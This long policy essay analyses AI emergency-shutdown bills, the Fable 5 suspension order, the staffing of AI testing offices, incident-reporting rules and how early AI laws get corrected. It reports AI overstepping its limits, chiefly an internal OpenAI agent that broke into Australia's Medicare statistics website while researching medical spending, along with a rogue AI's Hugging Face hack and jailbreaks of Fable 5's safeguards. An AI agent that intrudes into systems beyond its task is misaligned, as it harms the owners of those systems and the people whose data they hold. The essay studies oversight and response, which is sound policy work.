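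Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, and told Bloomberg Government that "it can be done in a lame duck session". The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, so the bill may have a better chance in the next Congress, when there would also be time to correct its wording.

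### The abuse objection

A president's appointees would decide when to use either American power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls this the catch in Lieu's bill. Winter and Bullock left emergency powers out of their strategy for a similar reason, and they had a recent example.

In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Congress had written the underlying laws to protect sensitive government systems from equipment and software that an adversary might sabotage. Reuters described the designation as retaliation.

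Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that the company would probably show that officials had punished it for its public criticism. But in April an appeals court in Washington, giving more weight to the military's needs, refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law while the court considered the case. Court review can restrain a government, but judges are often reluctant to overrule officials who invoke national security.

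The Fable order came a few months later and applied to the same company, but that alone does not show that Lutnick was retaliating. The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which makes it more plausible that the motive was a general worry about hacking. Reuters' source said that the government had approved Fable 5's release, but Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* relayed a report that officials had earlier tried to stop it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a sincere mistake or a pretext without seeing the evidence behind it.

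Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to end open-ended declarations. A declared emergency now expires after a year unless the president renews it, and each chamber must meet every six months to consider ending it. But presidents keep renewing them. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, and dozens of others have accumulated since.

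For four decades, Congress largely ignored its duty to review these emergencies. It could originally end one without the president's consent, but the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. To end an emergency, Congress now needs the president to sign a resolution, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to build a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override him.

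The statute behind export controls lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls going under a declared emergency until Congress passed a new statute in 2018. Nobody hurried, partly because most people in the field thought the controls were necessary, and a useful emergency measure can remove the pressure to write a proper law.

The courts have been slow as well. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency statute did not allow Trump to impose tariffs, but importers had by then been paying them for about a year. A delay like that could destroy an AI company's investment in a new model even if the company eventually won its case.

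These examples are a strong argument against an open-ended power like the one in the Kill Switch Act, but a weaker one against having any emergency law. In June, the government had no power designed for the purpose, and officials found a substitute with fewer safeguards than either bill would provide. A narrow statute gives courts a standard for judging an order. But it is an improvement only if it prevents officials from using substitutes, and the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause does not fully do that.

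### What each safeguard costs in speed

An official who already has grounds for an emergency order can write them on a page in an hour or two and put secret details in a classified annex. A full technical assessment might take days or weeks, so the FRONTIER bill sensibly allows a provisional order without one. Officials who cannot write even that page probably do not know enough to shut down a widely used product.

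Notice costs more, and how much depends on the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a reported danger has a 20% chance of being real, and that a real danger has a 1% chance each day of causing a $10 billion attack. Waiting one day for the developer's reply then costs $20 million on average. If a mistaken order would cost $360 million and the reply would prevent half of all mistakes, notice saves $144 million on average, far more than the delay costs. But if criminals are already preparing an attack and the daily chance is 20%, the same delay costs $400 million, which is more than notice saves. These figures support the FRONTIER bill's rule of giving notice unless the danger is too close.

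Anthropic's reply in June would have been easy to check. The company could have run the Amazon prompts on its older models over the weekend and shown officials the results.

A narrow order takes no longer to write than a broad one, but somebody has to be able to carry it out. Nobody could carry out Lutnick's order, so a rule about foreign nationals became a global shutdown. Section 8 would let the Secretary restrict particular uses, customers or channels, or require a specific safeguard. In the Fable case, the Secretary could have told Anthropic to send requests about software flaws to an older model until it had fixed the bypass. Anthropic's new safeguard does much the same thing by passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

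The best part of the Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to suspend an account, cut off users or shut down a whole system. The department would also consider requiring intermediate steps, such as slowing a model down or disabling one ability. Building these controls takes time, but companies would do it before an emergency. Congress could combine this duty with section 8's procedure to get an order that is both faster and narrower than Lutnick's.

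An expiry date does not slow the first order. Officials have to spend time later justifying a renewal, and there is some risk of releasing a model that is still dangerous. The National Emergencies Act shows that a deadline does little if the same person can renew indefinitely. The FRONTIER bill is somewhat stricter, because each renewal requires a new finding on current facts and a court can review it. Requiring a judge's approval or a vote of Congress for every renewal after the first would be stricter still, and would leave the government at least seven months to make its case.

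A court can also review the order after it takes effect, so that the review doesn't delay it. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance for foreign intelligence without a court order, but must apply for one within seven days and end the surveillance if the court refuses. A similar rule for AI would let an order take effect at once but lapse after a week unless a judge reviews the evidence and approves it.

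The surveillance court has approved the great majority of the applications it receives, so nobody should expect a judge to catch every mistake. A judge would also need independent technical advice to decide whether a bypass was serious. But the government would have to show its evidence to someone outside the administration within days, which it did not have to do in June. That would mean a hard week for the department's lawyers and testers, which seems reasonable when the order has taken a product away from millions of people.

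The Kill Switch Act's 48-hour petition is quicker than this but much weaker. The company would ask the official who issued the order to reconsider it, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal. The company could go to the appeals court, but the bill does not require the court to hurry.

### What would settle the dispute

The argument over Fable 5 is partly about facts that could be tested. An independent team could run the prompts from the Amazon report on Fable 5 with its original safeguards and compare the results with those from other models on sale that week. If attackers gained something they could not get elsewhere, Commerce had good reason to act, even if it chose a poor method. If small, older models did just as well, the order protected nobody from that technique. The House members asked Lutnick for almost exactly this comparison.

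The testers would also need an agreed scale, because the two sides used the word "jailbreak" to mean very different things. Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. These measures are sensible, but a government should not let the companies it supervises decide what score justifies an order.

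A drill could test the claim that safeguards make emergency powers too slow. Officials would receive a realistic report of a dangerous model, write down their reasons for acting, hear from the developer, draft a narrow order and take it to a judge, while someone timed each step. If they could issue the order the same evening and reach the judge within a week, the claim would be much weaker. If notifying the developer took four days by itself, legislators would know which requirement to loosen.

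Fears of abuse are harder to test because officials will behave well in a drill, so the evidence would have to come from real orders over several years. It would be reassuring if the government treated developers with equally dangerous models alike, let orders lapse when companies had fixed the problem, and obeyed a court that ruled for a company it was fighting. Outsiders could judge this only from a public record of every order and its reasons. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so an order as short as the one against Fable 5 could lapse without the public seeing it.

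## Do public agencies have the information and staff to respond?

When the US government issued the Fable order, it had an office, CAISI, that could have told it how dangerous the model was. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but its results apparently had little influence. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, none of whom had a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

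### Three testing offices

CAISI is very small for its job. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, gives it a base budget of $11 million and asks Congress for another $16 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the total at $28 million instead of $27 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* says CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. Transformer's figure of about $15 million includes half of a two-year federal loan.

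The increase would pay for 34 new posts, only two of them for specialists in offensive hacking. The highest salary would be $169,279. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. In its calculation, NIST assumes that a quarter of the new posts' working time will go unfilled in the first year.

With the extra money, NIST expects CAISI to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four. The number of published evaluations is a poor measure of an office whose advice may matter most in the hours after a warning. CAISI also may not control that number, since Transformer reported that the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June.

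A bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would allow it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Congress had passed no regular spending bills for fiscal year 2027 when it began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), so CAISI started the year without a funding increase.

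Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISI. DSIT, the science and technology department that runs the institute, reported for 2025–26 that it had over 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. Transformer estimated in July that the institute had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which would put the institute's funding between $60 million and $90 million.

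The difference seems to show in the results. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. But the British institute cannot order developers to do anything. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it as a research organisation, and its influence depends partly on people such as Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister on AI.

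The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that the other two lack. In May 2024, the Commission announced plans for the office to employ more than 140 people, but that number included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical staff.

| | CAISI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $11 million base; $27 million requested for 2027 | Almost six times CAISI's, by Transformer's estimate of July 2026 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
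| Staff | Less than a third of the British institute's, by the same estimate; 34 more posts requested | Over 100 technical staff in 2025–26 | More than 140 of all kinds planned in May 2024 |
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Developers must give notice once they know a model will cross the compute threshold |
| Authority over developers | None | None | Can demand documents and access, and the Commission can fine |

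So a British tester who found a serious danger would have to persuade a company or a minister to act. A European official could start formal proceedings, but might need outside help to understand the model. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and a scientific panel can send formal alerts to the AI Office. Using outsiders is a reasonable way to cover a shortage of testers if the Commission has them under contract before it needs them.

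### How information reaches an agency

Access before release says little about how a company uses its models internally, which is where the breaches of 2026 began.

Incident reports can fill part of this gap. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Nathaniel Moran in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about certain events, including a model's attempts to evade oversight or to get into systems without permission. Developers would have seven days from when they knew of an event or reasonably believed that it had happened, and less time if serious harm was imminent. A developer that failed to report could face a fine of up to $2 million a day.

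The bill's best provision would require developers to report near misses, meaning serious incidents avoided only by luck, for example because the user lacked the skill to finish an attack. Aviation has collected confidential near-miss reports since the 1970s, which let investigators learn from far more events than crashes alone.

To encourage honesty, the bill would stop governments from using a report to regulate or punish the company that sent it. Taken literally, this means an agency that received 50 reports of the same failure from one developer could not use them to justify a stricter rule for that developer. An exception for preventing risks to national security or public safety may well cover such a rule, but a company's lawyers would surely contest it. Congress should say plainly that agencies may use the reports to write general rules.

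Audits are slower, since most of the laws and bills that require them call for one a year. They are most useful for checking whether a company has reported everything it should have. An auditor can compare a sample of the company's internal logs with the incidents it disclosed, which an agency that only receives reports cannot do.

Whistleblowers matter most when a company knows about a danger and has told nobody. California requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report. Managers must share the reports with the company's directors every quarter. The European AI Office opened a channel for anonymous tips in November 2025. These channels work best for grave dangers or clear violations. Because California's whistleblower law is limited, an employee who merely thinks the company is taking too long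 to notify a victim will often have no legal protection for reporting it outside the company.

### The June order and the bill to make review mandatory

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary route for testing models before release. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", who would get it before the public. The order expressly creates no licence or other mandatory clearance.

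The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had until 1 August to develop classified tests of hacking ability. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them, but a company may have to ask the government whether its model is covered. The tests measure only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not be covered.

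The order did not put CAISI in charge of the tests, though Transformer reported that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. The NSA has better access to secrets and more experience of hacking than CAISI. But it is an intelligence agency, and its conclusions will be much harder for outsiders to check.

On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make these reviews mandatory. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. They would also have to explain how they trained and tested it. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

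The NSA would have 30 days, which the government could extend by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. The bill is therefore stricter than OpenAI's blueprint, in which the testers could only advise, but both would let the developer deploy if the government missed the deadline.

As with OpenAI's plan, a shortage of reviewers would weaken the law. Suppose developers submit 30 new or modified models a year and the NSA has enough staff for 20 thorough reviews. Either at least ten models would be released without a finished review, or the NSA would have to spend a third less effort on each to finish all 30.

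Staffing for an average month would not be enough either, because developers often release models close together to keep up with their rivals. A company might also answer the NSA's questions slowly and let the deadline pass.

American merger law has a similar default with better protections. The government normally has 30 days to examine a large merger, and the companies may complete it if officials do nothing. But officials can extend the deadline by asking for more information, and they can still sue after it passes. In 2021, when filings surged, the Federal Trade Commission began warning some companies that its investigations were still open and that they would be merging at their own risk.

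Congress could add both protections to the American AI Security Act. Stopping the clock would remove the incentive to answer slowly, and a power to restrict the model later would keep a missed deadline from amounting to approval. That power would be no use once a developer had published a model's weights, so the NSA should first review models whose weights will be published. The NSA should also have to publish how many deadlines it misses, because legislators may not otherwise notice that it needs more staff.

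Gottheimer also wants more people and money for CISA, which would issue the shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, $77 million more than in 2026. The increase alone is seven times CAISI's base budget, though CISA also has to protect government networks and help defend hospitals, water systems and power grids.

### The Medicare breach

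In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. Documents released to the Australian parliament in November show how long each part of the delay that followed lasted. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* set out the timeline in Australian time.

The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into the Medicare site early on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States. It took some non-public statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen anyone's personal records. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dated the breach to 18 July, but the later documents and OpenAI's account put it in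 June.

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. The company waited 29 more days, until 10 September, to tell the Australian government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

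The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, opened the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

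Some of this was reasonable, since Services Australia had rated the impact as low and wanted to confirm the flaw first. But the AI Safety Institute could have helped explain the agent's behaviour, and Services Australia had not contacted it before a minister's aide asked.

The table shows how several reporting rules would apply to the case, assuming that each rule covered the breach and that OpenAI learned of it on 12 August. The European and New York deadlines come from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

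| Rule | Latest date for notice | Days after the breach | Who would hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (what happened) | 10 September | 83 | Services Australia |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, 7 days | 19 August | 61 | US Commerce Department |
| EU code of practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 59 | European AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, 72 hours | 15 August | 57 | US Commerce Department |
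| New York's RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | 57 | New York state |
| Hypothetical rule: check logs within 14 days, then 72 hours to notify | 6 July | 17 | The victim and its government |

The choice between a three-day and a seven-day deadline matters much less than it seems, because both start only when the developer learns of the incident. Either could have removed most of the 29 days after the developer learned of it, but none of the 54 days before. A duty to check the logs of agents with internet access would have saved far more time, if the check had detected the incident.

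Checking agents' runs for break-ins is expensive. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of past incidents. At that rate, CAISI's entire base budget would last about 22 days. Developers could reduce the cost by screening every run automatically and examining only the suspicious ones. It is fairer for the company that runs the agents to pay for this than for every website owner to look for break-ins.

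It also matters who receives the report, because a report to the Commerce Department would have helped Australia only if American officials passed it on, and Moran's bill would not require anyone to tell the victim. The best rule for this case would require the developer to notify both the victim and its government within 72 hours, even if the developer had only partial information. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had learned this lesson, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that the company now supports mandatory reporting. Governments would have to name a contact who is on duty at all hours.

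Many rules might not have covered the breach. California's 24-hour deadline applies when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and officials could reasonably have called the theft of some health statistics minor. The breach was worrying mainly because an agent broke into a government system without being asked to. Moran's bill handles this better than most because it covers the model's behaviour as well as the damage. Its exclusion for behaviour that a developer deliberately provokes in a test would not apply, since the agent had been asked to research medical spending.

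A broad reporting rule could bring in more reports than a small office can read. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and other developers would have incidents to report too. A short standard form and a fast track for the worst cases would help, but staff would still have to read the rest, because a series of minor break-ins may be an early sign of a major one.

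### A new office with little behind it

The FRONTIER Act would give most of this work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Critics say the bill gives this office many tasks but little foundation. The text supports them, since the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions section.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, set up licensing for verification organisations and build a secure system for incident reports. After that, the Under Secretary's office would have to read the incident reports, audits and risk summaries, grant and supervise licences, review the Act's thresholds and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. The bill authorises no money for the office, gives it no special power to hire technical experts and lets it charge only limited fees. It does not mention CAISI,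 an office whose staff already know how to do some of this work.

An earlier draft from the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million for CAISI. The difference may be procedural, since Transformer reported that a House rule had stopped members from adding money above a $20 million ceiling to a separate bill on CAISI. Congress can also fund an office later through its annual spending bills. But the 180 days would start when the Act became law, and the Secretary would first have to find someone to run the office. Congress could fix this by giving CAISI the job, with the money and hiring powers in the earlier draft, and starting the 180 days once the office has a director and a budget.

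### Emergency plans and exercises

China has gone further than most countries in including AI in its general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. The committee also advised companies on how to prepare for incidents, monitor for them, respond and recover.

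Unlike CAISI, Chinese regulators also have a legal right to assessments before release. Since 2023, services that could influence public opinion have had to register and pass a security assessment. But regulators use these assessments largely to check content, including whether it upholds "core socialist values". China has a detailed emergency plan, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that its preparation for catastrophic risks remains underdeveloped. They recommend that China require developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards.

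Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, thinks governments should prepare agreements and powers they can use straight after a crisis. It cites the 2016 deal to phase down HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, which countries reached fairly quickly because a draft had been ready for years. It also recommends rapid-response teams drawn from the AI safety institutes of allied countries. Such teams would suit a case like the Medicare breach, where the victim was in one country and the developer's engineers were in another. They would need security clearances and agreed access to models beforehand, because these usually take time to arrange.

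Some governments have begun to practise responding to AI incidents. In 2024 CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies. It used them to write a guide, published in January 2025, to what information companies should share and how the government would use it. The guide is useful, but sharing under it is voluntary, and a tabletop exercise does not show whether staff could be reached at a weekend.

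Pandemic exercises show that governments can identify the right problems in a drill and still change little. In Britain's Exercise Cygnus in 2016, officials found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, months after COVID-19 arrived. In 2019, an American exercise called Crimson Contagion revealed confusion about which federal agency was in charge, as well as shortages of money and equipment. Many of the same problems recurred the next year.

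### What a credible test of readiness would measure

A credible test would come without warning, perhaps late on a Friday, and would begin with an incomplete report from someone outside the government. Evaluators would measure how long the report took to reach a person who could understand it, and how long that person took to get working access to the model. The Medicare breach provides a baseline. The email went unread for 36 hours, and Australia's AI specialists did not hear of it for nine days.

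The testers should also have to reach their own conclusion without relying on the developer's explanation. Evaluators could give them one model with a known dangerous ability and another falsely reported to be dangerous, and see whether they can tell the two apart. Running both cases in the same week as a real release would show whether the office has enough staff for a busy period.

Detection needs a separate test, because most of the delay in the Medicare case came before anyone knew about the breach. With a developer's permission, evaluators could plant records of a simulated break-in among its agent logs and measure how long the company takes to find them and notify the right people. They could also send a simulated agent against a government website to see whether the site's owners notice.

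Evaluators should also check whether the officials who made the decision had read the testers' findings and could explain why they accepted or rejected them. CAISI might have passed every technical part of such a test in June and still had little effect on the Fable order. The government should set the pass marks beforehand, publish the results with any secrets removed, and repeat the test within a year to see whether it has fixed any failures.

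## Can early rules be corrected when they prove wrong?

A legislature that writes a bad rule may leave it in force for decades, and much of the opposition to early AI law rests on this fear. Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect".

Nearly everyone accepts that early rules are often wrong. How hard they are to change matters more for the timing of AI law, because a government that can easily undo a mistake has much less reason to wait.

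### The usual examples

In 1992 American record companies were worried about digital audio tape, which let people make perfect copies of a recording. The Audio Home Recording Act required makers of digital recorders to block copies of copies and pay a royalty on each machine. In return, it protected people from lawsuits for copying music at home. But the Act left out ordinary computers, and in 1999 an appeals court ruled that it did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, because the Rio copied its music from a computer's hard drive.

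So the Act missed most of what happened to music over the next decade, but it did not stop anyone from selling MP3 players or keep record companies from suing file-sharing services. Its main lasting harm seems to have been some pointless litigation, including a case about car stereos that ran until 2020. The Act shows that a rule can target the wrong technology without doing much lasting damage.

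A 1986 law on electronic privacy is much better evidence of lock-in. Storage was expensive then, so Congress assumed that people had abandoned any email they left on a server for more than 180 days, and it let investigators read those messages without a warrant. Webmail made this assumption clearly wrong. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never passed the bill. An appeals court and the email companies have limited the damage, but Congress has not corrected the rule.

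Winter and Bullock's main AI example is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones, and reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock conclude that the $100 million threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, and that changing it would have required a new bill.

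DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, but SB 1047 also counted only the cost of training, so the comparison is fair. DeepSeek's model would have been exempt even without the bill's cost threshold. Its base model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold. The bill would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027. The example is therefore better evidence against judging a model's danger by the resources used to train it than against writing rules early.

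Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill would affect only very large businesses. If so, legislators can't simply leave such numbers to an agency next time, because a bill may not pass without a fixed number.

Amodei's remark that minor requirements can absorb 95% of compliance effort is about whether early rules are wrong, not whether they can be corrected. Anthropic was free to rewrite the policy he was describing, and did so in 2024 and 2026. But a rule that is easy to correct is also easy to weaken, and Anthropic used the same freedom to drop its pledge to pause.

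Colorado replaced an early AI law two years after passing it, which shows that legislators can change such rules, whether or not the new ones are better. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024 to prevent discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026, before the Act took effect, legislators replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the original law, but no court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

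### Ways to build in correction

Legislators who expect to make mistakes can let an agency define the terms most likely to go out of date, such as "frontier model". The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would delegate only part of this power, since the Under Secretary could raise its coverage thresholds but not lower them. The bill would require a review at least every two years that takes account of better algorithms, even though these are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Any change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

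A scheduled review forces someone to look at a rule, but usually doesn't change it. California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would still have to pass them. Reviews are most useful when the reviewer can act on the findings or when legislators must vote on them.

A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators because the law ends if they do nothing. It also helps anyone who would gain from the law ending, since they only have to delay its renewal. From 2007 the US required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorist attacks, under a programme that Congress had to keep renewing. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected and the programme lapsed. AI developers could likewise end a safety duty by delaying its renewal, so sunset clauses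 suit emergency powers better than basic duties such as incident reporting.

Legislators can also require developers to meet a goal and let them choose the method. Suppose a 2023 law had required developers to give every model a particular set of biology questions. Today's best models pass most such tests, so developers would still be running a test they learn little from. A duty to keep the risk of biological misuse acceptably low would have let them switch to better tests. Setting goals in this way is probably the best answer to Amodei's worry about wasted effort.

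The drawback of rules that set goals is that somebody has to decide what is acceptable. Two competent verification organizations could easily disagree about whether a model met the FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risks. Goals therefore work best when a regulator also publishes detailed methods and can revise those methods without a new statute.

### What Congress can leave to an agency

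When Congress delegates a decision to an agency, the Constitution requires it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under this rule only in 1935, and in 2025 it upheld a broad delegation over telephone subsidies. A law that let an agency adjust thresholds according to catastrophic risk, and listed the factors to consider, would very probably survive.

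The major questions doctrine is a more serious obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court said an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. An agency with the power to update the definition of a frontier model could probably lower the threshold from 10²⁶ calculations to 10²⁵, but it almost certainly could not use that power to require a licence from every business that uses AI.

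In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court also ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but it accepted that Congress may expressly ask an agency to define a term. Congress should therefore name the terms an agency may redefine and say whether the agency may both raise and lower a threshold. The FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering thresholds is a political choice, because nothing in these cases requires it.

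Rulemaking is slow even when Congress has clearly delegated the authority. An agency must normally publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its decision, which often takes a year or more before anyone sues. Congress can then cancel the rule with a resolution signed by the president, and the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule without a new statute. An agency that regulated too early could therefore lose its power to regulate later, a form of lock-in that critics of early law rarely mention.

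### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines most of these tools. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have been taking effect in stages since then (Cooley, 2026). The most contested duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties.

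| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties to tell people about AI systems and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Generally unchanged |
| Two new bans, on AI-made sexual imagery without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
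| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission can change some parts of the Act by itself through delegated acts. These take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can use them to raise or lower the compute threshold for the most powerful models and add other measures of their abilities. It can also add or remove high-risk uses within eight areas, such as employment and policing. Congress cannot keep the same check in the United States, because under the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling on legislative vetoes, one chamber alone cannot block a rule.

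The Commission cannot add a ninth area, ban a practice, raise the maximum fines or move the main start dates. It must regularly review the bans, but Parliament and the Council would have to change them. Winter and Bullock note that the statute also fixes the choice to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. This has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one. The Commission can publish guidance on such questions but cannot switch to regulating companies.

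### What the Omnibus corrected

The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and they took effect just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026. The first high-risk duties were due to start six days after that. The EU can evidently amend its AI law much faster than it passed the original when the main institutions want to, but a capability that doubles every four months would have quadrupled in that time.

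There was a practical case for the delay. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to comply, and some member states had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Starting on time would have meant punishing companies for breaking rules that nobody had fully explained. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendments, notes that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it also expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

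But the Commission was also under considerable pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Trump administration was complaining about European technology rules. A Commission spokesman said that month there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. Companies that had spent money preparing for August 2026 gained little from it, and next time they may wait to see whether the deadline moves.

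The Omnibus is good evidence that the EU can correct a timetable, but weak evidence that it can correct a rule based on experience, because the high-risk duties had never applied and nobody had learned whether they worked. The delay was defensible, but the EU made a mistake when it agreed to dates without making sure that the standards would be ready, and it could do so again.

The Commission first proposed to start the duties once it had confirmed that standards and other help were available, with final dates in case that took too long. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty, and the adopted text has only fixed dates, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another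 delay.

None of this is strong evidence about the duties on frontier model providers, which began in August 2025 and stayed in place. The Commission's power to move the compute threshold is a better test of whether the EU can keep those duties up to date.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a well-known example of an early rule that governments tightened repeatedly. It originally required countries to halve their use of five CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by the end of the century. Scientists soon showed that this was not enough. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996.

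They could move this fast because the treaty distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the timetable or the size of the cuts for chemicals already on the list. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they can't, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The change binds every party about six months after formal notice, without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years, so the parties get regular evidence to act on.

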